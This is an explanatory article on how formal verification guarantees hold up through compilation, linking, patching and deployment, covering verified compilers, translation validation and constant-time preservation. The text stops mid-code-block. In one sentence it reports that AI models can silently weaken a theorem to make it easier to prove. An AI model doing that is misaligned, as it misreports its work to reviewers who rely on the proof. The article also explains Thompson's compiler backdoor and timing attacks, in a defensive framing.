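# Whether formal verification survives compilation, disassembly and patching in deployed software

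## What is proved about a program, and what then happens to the program

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a program meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the program must do or must never do. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing runs the program on only some of them. For decades, the work involved confined the method to a few small programs. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of under ten thousand lines of C, took roughly twenty person-years (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). AI agents have since greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs, all written by the company's model Claude, of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As a result,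 much more software will probably be labeled "verified", including software that has changed since the proofs were written.

### From source text to running program

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A processor cannot execute source code directly, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a linker joins these with libraries, which are ready-made code that many programs share. The result is a binary, a file of instructions and data. When a user starts the program, a loader copies the binary into memory, fills in addresses that were unknown until then and jumps to the first instruction. Many programs load their libraries only at this point (dynamic linking), so two computers with the same binary can execute different code.

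The proof is kept in separate files. A proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle is a program in which people or AI agents write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small checker inside it verifies every step. Lim and colleagues put the typical proof for one of those libraries at about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read a proof that the checker has accepted. People do need to examine the trusted base, which is everything else that must be right for the theorem to hold of the running system. It includes the checker, the mathematical description of the processor, any unproved tools used along the way, the stated assumptions and the wording of the theorem.

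### The form of a verification theorem

Every theorem of this kind has four parts. An object $O$ runs in a model $M$ of a machine, under assumptions $A$, and has a property $P$:

$$\forall e \in \mathrm{Runs}_M(O):\quad A(e) \Rightarrow P(e)$$

In words: take any execution $e$ that the model allows for this object. If the assumptions hold in it, so does the property.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching at MIT. The proof covers the bytes of the built kernel file and an initial disk image, running on a model of eight RISC-V processor cores (RISC-V is an open processor design) with shared memory, devices and power failures. It establishes that the kernel maintains its internal rules in every execution. From this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich derive statements that a user can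 understand. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce is `hello world` or one of a short list of error messages.

That theorem does not require the system to produce any output, so a machine that did nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and they ran the system to confirm that it responds. They also say they have not proved that one process cannot leak data to another. They claim "the precise theorem statement" and reject the looser reading that xv6 is free of bugs.

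The theorems about the 123 libraries have the same form but cover a narrower property. Each object is a single RISC-V binary that contains a library and its fuzz harness, a small test program that feeds the library arbitrary bytes. The model covers the processor and a single-threaded Linux process. Each theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program terminates normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to show how much this property can miss. Its harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and can be proved never to crash. But the library miscalculates how much data remains after a first read. Reading twice is a legal use of the library, yet a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end.

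A proof's assumptions can be very specific. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about one binary for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' own virtual machine, that the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Such assumptions are not defects, and writing them out makes a theorem more useful because readers don't have to guess them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead name the properties and the thing that has them. That seems right, and a buyer could reasonably ask for the machine model and the assumptions as well.

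### Where a true proof can still mislead

The trusted base sometimes fails. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) describes how a malicious program could make Lean's checker accept a proof that 0 = 1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) instead exploits an optional Lean feature that runs compiled code in place of the logical definitions. For one string operation, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. That contradiction makes any statement provable, including Fermat's theorem. (Lean does list the extra assumption when a user checks which axioms a proof uses.) Machine models have errors too, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed one in the standard RISC-V model.

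seL4's record suggests that the proved part of a system is the least likely to contain defects. Its developers report no functional defect in verified code since they finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every category of things the proof assumes to be correct, including hardware behaviour, the compiler and start-up code. Those categories are not large. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of handwritten assembly for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

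Errors in the specification are harder to catch, because no checker can compare it with what people wanted. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, including an implementation of the encrypted-login protocol SSH. An agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys. Every proof passed and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof depended on it.

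### A change produces a different object

All these failures concern a program that has stayed the same. Most deployed programs do not.

A binary is a finite string of bytes, and a theorem proved about those bytes stays true of them permanently. If somebody recompiles a proved program with other settings, patches it or flips one of its bits, the result is a different binary, which the proof doesn't cover. The new binary may well have the same property, but nobody has shown that it does. The proof checker gives no warning of this, because the old proof is still correct about the old bytes and the checker will go on accepting it.

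Ordinary changes to how a program is built can take it outside the scope of its proof. According to *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the seL4 forum, the proof then covered the C code for only one combination of build options, with one platform, one processor and debugging switched off. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks automatically generated C code. It acknowledges that different compiler flags, another version of the compiler or a different compiler could change the meaning of the C program, and that users have to rule this out themselves.

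The changes that can invalidate a proof depend on which form of the program it covers. Philipp's proofs are about source code, which an ordinary unverified compiler then translates, so a compiler bug could void a guarantee that holds for the source. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the finished bytes, which removes the whole build toolchain from the trusted base, but the theorem doesn't cover a rebuilt kernel whose bytes differ even slightly. Anthropic's proofs about the 123 libraries likewise apply to specific binaries, compiled for RISC-V. Leip quotes the company acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different C library.

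In some cases the proof is about a model that doesn't match the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses the now common practice of having a language model read a program, write a mathematical model of it and prove things about the model. In one test it cites, researchers asked Claude to model the consensus code in Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the textbook algorithm from the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

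### A routine that checks a four-digit code

The relevant properties are easier to see in a small routine that compares a four-digit code, entered on a door lock for instance, with a stored secret.

```c
int check(const unsigned char entered[4]) {
    unsigned char secret[4];
    unsigned char diff = 0;
    load_secret(secret);              /* copy from protected storage */
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
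        diff |= entered[i] ^ secret[i];
    memset(secret, 0, 4);             /* wipe the working copy */
    return diff == 0;                 /* 1 means yes, 0 means no */
}
```

The operation `^` yields zero exactly when two digits are equal, and `|=` collects any difference into `diff`. The loop goes through all four digits even if the first is already wrong. Before returning, the routine overwrites its working copy of the secret with zeros. Its maker wants four things from it:

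1. It never touches memory it should not.
2. It says yes only on a match.
3. Its running time does not depend on the secret.
4. It leaves no copy of the secret in memory.

Property 2 again shows how much the wording matters. A routine that always returns "no" satisfies the property, so a maker who wants the door to open must also require a "yes" on every match.

Without property 3, the loop could stop at the first wrong digit. The answers would be the same, and properties 1 and 2 would still hold. But a guess with a correct first digit would take slightly longer than one without, so an attacker who timed the responses precisely could find the first digit in at most ten tries, then the second, and so on. This would take at most forty guesses, while blind guessing could take ten thousand.

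Properties 1 and 2 are properties of single runs. Each run either has them or lacks them, and one recorded bad run is enough to refute them. Property 3 is different, because no single run can violate it. A run that takes 80 nanoseconds is neither good nor bad until someone sets it beside a run with the same entered code and another secret. The claim has the form

$$\forall x, s, t:\quad \mathrm{leak}(x, s) = \mathrm{leak}(x, t)$$

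where $x$ is the entered code, $s$ and $t$ are two possible secrets, and $\mathrm{leak}$ is whatever the observer can measure. The general idea, that what an observer sees must not vary with the secret, goes by the name of noninterference, and researchers call properties that compare runs hyperproperties. For timing, the usual choice of $\mathrm{leak}$ contains no clock at all. In the constant-time policy that Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, sets out, the observer learns the outcome of every branch and every memory address that the program touches, and in some versions also the size of the operands in arithmetic whose duration varies. A program is constant-time if none of that depends on secrets. The yes or no at the end does depend on the secret, of course, and the maker has to permit that much, because a lock that revealed nothing about its code could not open.

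Property 4 can be stated about single runs or as a comparison between runs. The single-run version, "the four bytes of `secret` are zero when the routine returns", is easy to check in the source, but it is weaker than what the maker wants because a copy of the secret might survive somewhere else. The stronger version requires that, for the same entered code and the same answer, memory outside protected storage is identical after the routine returns, whatever the secret was.

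### Accident, hostile input and the hostile machine holder

Whether a guarantee is good enough depends on what might go wrong, and three cases need separate treatment.

The first is accident, such as a compiler upgrade or a corrupted bit in memory. Proofs usually assume that the hardware works correctly, but a theorem can cover hardware faults if the machine model includes them. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) do this for native code on RISC-V, using a model whose possible executions include the faulty ones.

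Proofs are strongest against hostile input, where an attacker chooses what the program reads but can change nothing else, because a proof that holds for every input also covers malicious ones. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which an AI agent performed about 105 million test runs on lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof that decompression restores the original data. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a buffer overflow in the Lean language's runtime system, which the proof assumes is correct, and a crash in the part of the program that reads archive headers, which no proof covered. A crafted 156-byte file could trigger either bug.

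The machine holder is whoever controls the computer on which the software runs, and may be hostile to the software's maker. Such a holder can pause the lock's routine between `load_secret` and `memset` and read the secret out of memory, or alter a few bytes so that the routine accepts every attempt. Either way the holder can open the door, even though Property 2 remains proved of the maker's binary. Most verification theorems do not account for a hostile holder. The seL4 proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, Leip's assumes no interference from outside the process, and *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a set of proofs about a system for controlling AI programs, excludes compromised execution environments from its model.

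### The steps after the proof

Even carefully built software passes through several tools before it runs. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety system in which a generator writes C code, a compiler with its own machine-checked correctness proof translates the C into machine code, and any of several ordinary linkers can then assemble the pieces. A proof about a routine's source code does not by itself show that the later steps preserve what was proved.

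| Step | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | A compiler translates the source, and may reorder or delete code as it does so | Which of the four properties does the binary still have? |
| Linking | A linker joins the routine with libraries | Does the added code meet the proof's assumptions? |
| Disassembly | An auditor or attacker turns the bytes back into readable instructions | Does the recovered text match what the processor will do? |
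| Patching | The maker, or someone else, changes the source or the binary | How much of the old proof carries over? |
| Loading | A loader, sometimes after decrypting the file, places the program in memory | Are the bytes in memory the ones in the theorem? |
| Execution | The machine holder runs the program | What can the holder read or change, and could anyone else tell? |

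## Preserving correct behaviour through compilation

A proof about the C source of `check` does not cover the compiled machine code. To extend the proof to the binary, somebody has to show that the compiler preserved the program's meaning. They can either prove the compiler correct once, for every program it translates, or leave it unproved and check each translation afterwards.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

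The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which translates a large subset of C and has a correctness proof in Rocq. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines correctness through observable behaviours. A behaviour $B$ records all the program's input and output, and whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation. The notation $S \Downarrow B$ means that the source program $S$ can execute with behaviour $B$, and $C \Downarrow B$ means the same for the compiled program $C$.

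It would be natural to demand that $S$ and $C$ have exactly the same behaviours, but Leroy gives two reasons why this is too strict. C leaves the order of evaluation open in some expressions, and the compiler has to pick one order, so the compiled program can have fewer behaviours than the source. Also, if the source divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may drop the division, and the compiled program then runs normally where the source went wrong. The usable theorem is therefore

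$$S\ \text{safe} \;\Rightarrow\; \forall B:\ (C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B)$$

If no execution of the source program goes wrong, then anything the compiled program does is something the source could have done. This holds whenever the compiler produces output. The compiler may instead stop with an error message, and Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified.

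Compilation therefore preserves every property of single runs that concerns observable behaviour. If $S$ is safe and all its behaviours satisfy some specification $\mathrm{Spec}$, then all behaviours of the compiled program also satisfy $\mathrm{Spec}$.

1. Take any behaviour $B$ of $C$. By the theorem, $B$ is also a behaviour of $S$.
2. Every behaviour of $S$ satisfies $\mathrm{Spec}$ and none goes wrong, so the same is true of $B$.

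Nobody has to repeat the compiler proof for a new specification. In the door lock, property 1 (no forbidden memory access) still holds after compilation because the compiled program cannot go wrong. Property 2 (yes only on a match) also holds if a "yes" has an effect outside the program, such as a signal to the latch. The theorem does not cover timing or secrets left in memory, because $B$ includes neither.

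### The simulation proof

Reconstructing a source execution from optimised machine code is hard, so CompCert's proof goes from source to compiled code. It shows that if the source program $S$ has a behaviour $B$ that doesn't go wrong, then the compiled program $C$ has it too. If $C$ is deterministic, meaning that its inputs determine everything it does, then $B$ is its only behaviour, so every behaviour of $C$ is also a behaviour of $S$, as the theorem requires.

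To prove this for one compiler pass, the developers define a relation between source states and compiled states and show that execution maintains it. Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, use a very small example, the statement `x := x + 1`, which their compiler turns into four instructions for an idealised processor. The relation is that the memory cell $a_x$ holds the value of `x`. If `x` starts at 7, the execution looks like this:

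| Source | Instruction | Register $r_0$ | Register $r_1$ | Cell $a_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` is 7 | (start) | anything | anything | 7 |
| no step | load $r_0$ from $a_x$ | 7 | anything | 7 |
| no step | put 1 in $r_1$ | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| no step | add $r_1$ to $r_0$ | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| `x` becomes 8 | store $r_0$ in $a_x$ | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The relation holds at the start and at the end. The real proof shows this for any value and every kind of statement in the language, and induction extends the result to executions of any length.

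Passes that delete code need more care. If the compiler removes an assignment to a variable that the program never reads again, the versions before and after the pass no longer agree on every variable, so the relation for that pass requires agreement only on variables still in use. If the source could also keep taking steps while the compiled program took none, the proof might match a source program that runs forever with a compiled program that has stopped. Developers prevent this by defining a number that falls with every unmatched step and cannot fall forever.

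CompCert chains together proofs that each compiler pass preserves the program's behaviour. The version that Leroy describes has 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. The parser, which runs before these passes, and the assembler and linker, which run after them, were unproved.

### How undefined behaviour removes a safety check

The theorem's premise, that $S$ is safe, is easy to overlook. C gives no meaning to some operations, and one of them is adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for the type. A compiler may assume that such undefined behaviour never happens. The following function should report whether a 16-byte header fits into a buffer at position `start`, which is never negative:

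```c
int header_fits(int start, int size) {
    if (start + 16 < start)       /* has the sum wrapped round? */
        return 0;
    return start + 16 <= size;
}
```

On ordinary processors, a sum that is too large wraps round to a negative number, and the programmer added the `if` to catch this. But an optimising compiler may assume that nothing overflows, which makes `start + 16` greater than `start`, so it may treat the condition as false and delete the check. If `start` is 2,147,483,640, the sum typically wraps to −2,147,483,640, which is less than any buffer size. Without the check, the function then returns 1 for a position about two billion bytes into a buffer that may hold a few hundred.

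The compiler's output is correct here, because the source wasn't safe for that input. Writing the test as `size >= 16 && start <= size - 16` avoids the overflow.

Whether a program is safe also depends on whose definition of C the proof uses. Leroy's definition fixes the result of signed overflow, so under CompCert the original check would still work. Somebody could prove `header_fits` correct under that definition, build it with GCC, and end up with a valid proof and a binary without the check. (GCC has an option, `-fwrapv`, that makes signed arithmetic wrap, so even a single compiler flag can decide whether a proof applies.)

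### Checking one translation at a time

Many projects cannot change their compiler. Translation validation lets them keep it and adds a validator, a program that takes the source and output of one compilation and tries to show that the output does only what the source allows. No validator can succeed on every correct translation, because the general problem is undecidable. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler combined with a validator that has been proved correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler does, with each build either failing or producing correct code.

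Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, used this approach to extend the seL4 proof from 9,500 lines of C to the kernel's binary. They compiled the kernel with an unmodified GCC 4.5.1. For each function in the C proof, they compared the formal meanings of the C and the machine instructions, and proved that the instructions allow no behaviour that the C does not. This worked for the kernel at optimisation level 1 and for most of it at level 2, where the compiler rearranges code more heavily. They left out the assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware, as the C proof had. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* mentions a later toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V.

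The proof relied on SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas about numbers and bit patterns. These solvers are large and mostly unverified, so they belong to the trusted base. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on replaying the result in Isabelle, which has a much smaller checker.

Alive2 is a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and the Rust compiler. It compares a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after an optimisation, using a solver to look for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports that Alive2 detected 121 violations on LLVM's own unit tests.

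A validator can reject a correct translation (a false alarm) or accept a wrong one (a missed alarm). False alarms come to light when people investigate them. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe two searches for missed alarms in Alive2. In one, they generated random functions, altered each slightly, ran both versions and kept only the pairs that gave different results. Alive2 should reject every such pair. The other search was a by-product of Minotaur, an optimiser that proposes huge numbers of more efficient replacements for code and relies on Alive2 to reject the wrong ones, which are the majority. A missed alarm would probably cause some program compiled with Minotaur to fail its tests. The two searches found very little. Regehr still suspects that missed alarms exist, most likely in Alive2's handling of function attributes (promises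 about a function that the compiler may rely on), which neither search exercised much.

Some of Alive2's limits are deliberate. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that it checks integers only at chosen sizes and follows loops only to a fixed depth. A fixed depth is enough for `check`, whose loop always ends after four iterations. But if a loop processes a file of any length, a check of eight iterations will miss an error that first appears in the ninth. A Lean proof can cover every iteration by induction, and the paper uses language models to write such proofs.

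### Where the defects were

In 2011 Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr published a large test of C compilers using Csmith, their generator of random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so any disagreement exposed an error in at least one compiler. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert had some too, but these were outside the proof, in the front end and in an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. About six processor-years of testing found no case where the proved passes produced wrong code.

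Ordinary compilers still have many such errors. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a random tester for ptxas, which produces the final instructions for Nvidia's graphics processors. AI models wrote the entire tester. In three days it found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiles, and a week later it had found about 80, though some probably share a cause.

Rinard asks a similar question about a verified compiler that a coding agent wrote. The compiler, Axon, translates a small language and combines the two routes. Its basic translation has a proof for all programs, while each of its unproved optimisations must produce a certificate that lists how the new code corresponds to the old. A proved checker examines the certificate and discards the optimisation if it finds a gap. The parser, the printer that writes assembly text and the model of the processor are unproved.

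Agents ran random instruction sequences both in the model and on a real ARM processor. In the first half-hour, 82% of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect. Rinard traces the defects to five errors, all in the printer or the model and therefore outside the proof. For some instructions, the printer wrote the result to one fixed register, regardless of which register the program named. The model put negative floating-point numbers in the wrong order. Axon's correctness theorem was true of the model, but the model differed from the real processor. After repairs costing about $19, another 4,600 sequences ran without a discrepancy.

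Testing the optimisations on nearly 14,000 random programs led to 14 repairs, mostly for faulty certificates or an overly strict checker, which affected only speed. One optimisation was wrong because it could put two variables in the same register while the program still needed one of them. The error was in unproved code, but the proved checker rejected the result, so the compiler produced no wrong binary.

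Rust's guarantee is different. Its compiler should reject any program that could misuse memory, unless the programmer has marked the code `unsafe`. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a five-line counterexample from the work behind Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The program takes a reference to an element of a two-dimensional array, but moves the inner array away and frees it while still computing the index. The borrow checker, which tracks references, doesn't connect the two actions, so the program compiles and reads freed memory. The bug had been in the compiler since April 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026, one of around 178 known issues of this kind.

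This fault also lay outside any proof, because the published proofs about Rust's type system concern mathematical models of the language, not the compiler's code. A proof that assumes that safe Rust is memory-safe may therefore start from a false premise, in which case the theorem about compilation guarantees nothing. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports bugs in Rust's standard libraries with the same effect.

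The overflow beneath lean-zip, the verified compression program, was also outside the proof. It was in the runtime library that every compiled Lean program needs. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $n + 24$ bytes of memory, according to kirancodes.me. A malicious ZIP header can set $n$ to $2^{64}-1$, the largest 64-bit number. The sum then wraps round to 23, and the runtime tries to read $n$ bytes of the file into a 23-byte block.

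### Programs made of several modules

CompCert's original theorem covers complete programs, but most software consists of separately compiled modules, often in more than one language. Proofs about modules are harder to preserve through compilation. A proof that a module never goes wrong usually covers what happens after it calls another module. A theorem about compiling the first module alone assumes nothing about how the other module behaves, so it cannot show that the compiled code preserves the source code's behaviour after the call.

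Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, deal with this by attaching conditions to every call and return between modules. Each module must stay safe as long as the others meet the conditions, a property they call open safety. Their test case is a hash map written partly in C and partly in Owlang, a simplified relative of Rust. An Owlang function computes `k % range`, and the C code uses the result as an array index. The caller must therefore pass a non-zero `range`, and the function must return a number below it. Owlang's compiler rules out the use of freed memory but not division by zero, so ruling out the latter takes a separate proof. Wu and colleagues derive the safety of the linked assembly program from proofs about the two modules. However, Owlang has no references or borrowing, and the Rust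 bug that Claude found was in the handling of references.

Users of a module also need to know what it does. Separation logic is a way of writing specifications that also state which memory a piece of code owns. For the earlier example, the specification is

$$\{x \mapsto n\}\ \ x := x + 1\ \ \{x \mapsto n+1\}$$

The code needs to own `x`, adds one to it and touches nothing else, so a caller who owns another variable `y` knows that `y` is unchanged. The compiled code also overwrites two registers, which the source specification doesn't mention, and a caller that kept a value in one of them would lose it. Abate and colleagues prove that their compiler turns a source proof into a specification for the compiled code that includes the registers:

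$$\{a_x \mapsto n * r_1 \mapsto q * r_0 \mapsto p\}\ \ [\![x := x+1]\!]\ \ \{a_x \mapsto n+1 * r_1 \mapsto 1 * r_0 \mapsto n+1\}$$

The symbol $*$ joins resources that do not overlap, and $p$ and $q$ are the values the registers held before. These specifications remain valid when a linker combines separately compiled modules. So far the result covers a small teaching language and an idealised assembly language.

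### Compiler proofs written by AI

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI models can now write comparable proofs much faster. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took around 96 hours, with a human guiding Claude but writing none of the proof. Human experts had spent several months on a similar pass, and Claude used their proof as a template.

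The template already contained the hardest idea. In that similar pass, the compiler adds function calls that have no counterpart in the source. After one source step, the compiled program is already past the point where a fresh compilation of the new source state would begin, and it cannot step backwards. The experts therefore required only that the two compiled programs be equivalent, not that one reach the other. It is less clear how well a model would do without such a template.

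The theorem covered only programs that terminate. A door lock's main loop never terminates, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for that product. Claude found a counterexample showing that the template's argument for nonterminating programs doesn't work for the new pass. In her later essay, Paraskevopoulou reports that AI models have since extended the proof to such programs. She also warns that models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so a reviewer has to read the theorem closely.

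The definition of the source language needs the same scrutiny. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes an agent-built compiler for Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Solidity has no formal specification apart from its existing compiler, so the project wrote its own, and Paradigm expects that many undetected differences remain between the two. The verified compiler also produced almost three times as much code as the ordinary one.

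### A backdoor in the compiler's own binary

In 1984 Ken Thompson described an attack that leaves no trace in source code. An attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler. One detects the source of the login program and adds a backdoor to the compiled program. The other detects the compiler's own source and adds both pieces to the compiled compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both pieces from its source. Anyone who uses the tampered binary to rebuild the compiler from the clean source gets another tampered binary.

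A correctness proof for the compiler doesn't prevent Thompson's attack. CompCert's theorem is about functions defined in Rocq. To run them, its developers translate them into OCaml and compile the result with an ordinary OCaml compiler, whose binary could contain the attack.

David A. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to detect a backdoor in a compiler's binary that is absent from its source. Let $A$ be the suspect binary, which should be the result of compiling the compiler's source $s$ with the compiler itself, and let $T$ be an unrelated compiler for the same language.

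1. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result, $A_1$, will have different bytes from $A$, because $T$ generates different instructions, but it should behave as $s$ prescribes.
2. Compile $s$ again, this time with $A_1$, to get $A_2$.
3. Compare $A_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

If the two files are identical, $A$ corresponds to its source, unless $T$ contains the same attack. A difference can have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the file, so the compiler has to produce the same output every time. A compiler whose source is openly malicious or wrong also passes the test.

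Another defence is to validate the final binary against the program's source. A backdoor in the login program would have no counterpart in the source, so the comparison would fail unless the attacker had also tampered with the validator.

### Choosing a route and checking the build

For new safety-critical C code on a supported processor, a verified compiler is usually the better choice. One proof covers every later build, which matters if the code changes often. However, the compiler restricts the language and probably produces slower programs than GCC or LLVM would.

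Translation validation makes more sense for a small, stable program that has to use an ordinary compiler, as seL4 did. The team must repeat it for every build, and some correct builds will fail because the validator cannot confirm that they are correct. The team may then have to lower the optimisation level or rewrite a function. Translation validation can also be combined with a verified compiler, as in CompCert, which has used proved validators for some optimisations. A third approach is to prove properties of the finished binary, as Anthropic did for its 123 libraries, so that the proof does not depend on the compiler.

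Whichever route a team takes, it should check several things in the actual build:

- The source proof and the compiler must use the same definition of the language, and someone must have proved the source free of undefined behaviour under that definition.
- The build log should show which compiler translated each file. A single build can easily send library code or assembly files to a different, unproved compiler.
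- The compiler version and flags must be the ones that the proof or validation covers. A validation result should also refer to the final linked file, whereas Alive2's results stop at LLVM's intermediate language.
- If the product is supposed to run forever, the theorem must cover programs that do not terminate.
- The unproved parts, including the parser, assembler, linker and runtime library, deserve most of the testing. Rinard's comparison of the processor model with a real processor found errors within half an hour and would be worth copying.
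- A second team should be able to rebuild the same binary, bit for bit, on another machine, preferably with a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test.

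## Security properties that a correct compiler can lose

A compiler with a complete correctness proof can still turn a secure door lock program into one that leaks the entry code. CompCert's theorem guarantees that any observable behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program could have had. This leaves three gaps. Attackers may learn a secret from something the theorem doesn't count as observable, such as running time. Secrecy may depend on the source program having several possible behaviours, and the compiler is allowed to drop some of them. An attacker may also link the compiled code with hostile machine code that can do things no source program could.

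### Running time and leftover memory

The lock's routine `check` always compares all four digits. A more obvious loop would stop at the first wrong one:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    if (entered[i] != secret[i])
        return 0;
return 1;
```

The early-exit loop lets an attacker find the secret code in at most 40 timed guesses. A compiler could produce it from the safe loop without violating a correctness theorem about input and output, because once `diff` is non-zero it stays non-zero, and leaving the loop early can't change the result. Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, give string comparison as a classic case. It looks like a single operation that leaks nothing in the source, but it can compile to a loop that exits at the first differing byte.

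The compiler may also remove the wipe at the end of `check`. The call `memset(secret, 0, 4)` writes to a local array that nothing reads again before the routine returns and the array ceases to exist. Compilers routinely delete such writes (dead-store removal) because no valid source program could detect the difference. The four digits then stay on the stack, the memory area for local variables, until another function overwrites them.

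C23, the newest version of the C standard, has a function for this purpose, `memset_explicit`. *Compiler optimization side channel* (Levine, 2024) mentions it as part of a small amount of work on clearing temporary data. The function clears only the array the programmer names. The compiler may have copied a digit into a register or another part of the stack, and C gives the programmer no way to refer to those copies. The compiler for Jasmin, a programming language for cryptography, can do better because it can determine how much stack each function uses. Barthe describes an extension that overwrites temporary data before a sensitive function returns, which protects the data even from an attacker who can then read the stack.

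### Constant-time as a comparison of two runs

To prove that a compiler preserves constant-time, its developers first have to add the leak to the formal model. Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte attach to every execution step a list of the branch outcomes and memory addresses that it leaks. The notation $a \xrightarrow{\,t\,}_n b$ means that $n$ steps lead from state $a$ to state $b$ and leak the list $t$. Let $\varphi$ relate starting states that differ only in their secrets. A program is constant-time if, for every $n$ and all such states,

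$$\varphi(a,a')\ \wedge\ a \xrightarrow{\,t\,}_n b\ \wedge\ a' \xrightarrow{\,t'\,}_n b' \;\Rightarrow\; t = t'\ \wedge\ (b\ \text{final} \Leftrightarrow b'\ \text{final})$$

In words: two runs that differ only in the secret must leak the same list, step by step, and finish at the same moment.

Suppose someone enters 1234. The early-exit loop leaks "equal, equal, different" if the stored code is 1299 but only "different" if it is 5678, so the loop isn't constant-time. The original `check` runs its loop four times and accesses the same addresses in both cases.

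A compiler preserves constant-time if it turns every safe constant-time program into another constant-time program. The obvious way to prove this would be to show that the compiled program leaks exactly what the source did, but most optimisations change the leak. If the compiler keeps a variable in a register instead of memory, for example, accesses to that variable disappear from the list. For such a pass it is enough to show that the source leak alone determines the compiled leak:

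$$\ell_C = f(\ell_S)$$

Here $f$ deletes the accesses to that variable. If two source runs have equal leaks $\ell_S$, applying $f$ to both gives equal leaks $\ell_C$.

For harder cases, Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte developed constant-time simulation, which relates four states at once, two from source runs and two from the matching compiled runs. An ordinary simulation proof already links each source run to its compiled run. Constant-time simulation also requires a proof that whenever the two source runs leak the same information, the corresponding steps of the compiled runs do too. The method reuses the compiler's existing correctness proof.

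In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues applied these ideas to CompCert, which by then had 20 passes. They changed the passes that did not preserve the constant-time property and made the compiler generate conditional moves, which choose between two values without a branch. They then proved that every pass of the modified compiler preserves the property, using the four-state method sparingly because it is the most laborious. The changes were mild, and Barthe's later survey calls it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers mostly preserve the constant-time property. One likely reason is that they optimise less aggressively than GCC or LLVM.

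Jasmin also has a machine-checked proof of constant-time preservation. Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues (2025) explain in *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* that Jasmin programmers control the code almost as closely as in assembly, but can still use named variables, loops and functions. The compiler performs few optimisations, so its output is predictable.

### How mainstream compilers break constant-time code

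Most cryptographic libraries reach their users through GCC or LLVM, which have no way of marking data as secret. Programmers therefore replace branches with arithmetic. The following code copies `y` into `x` only if the secret bit `b` is 1:

```c
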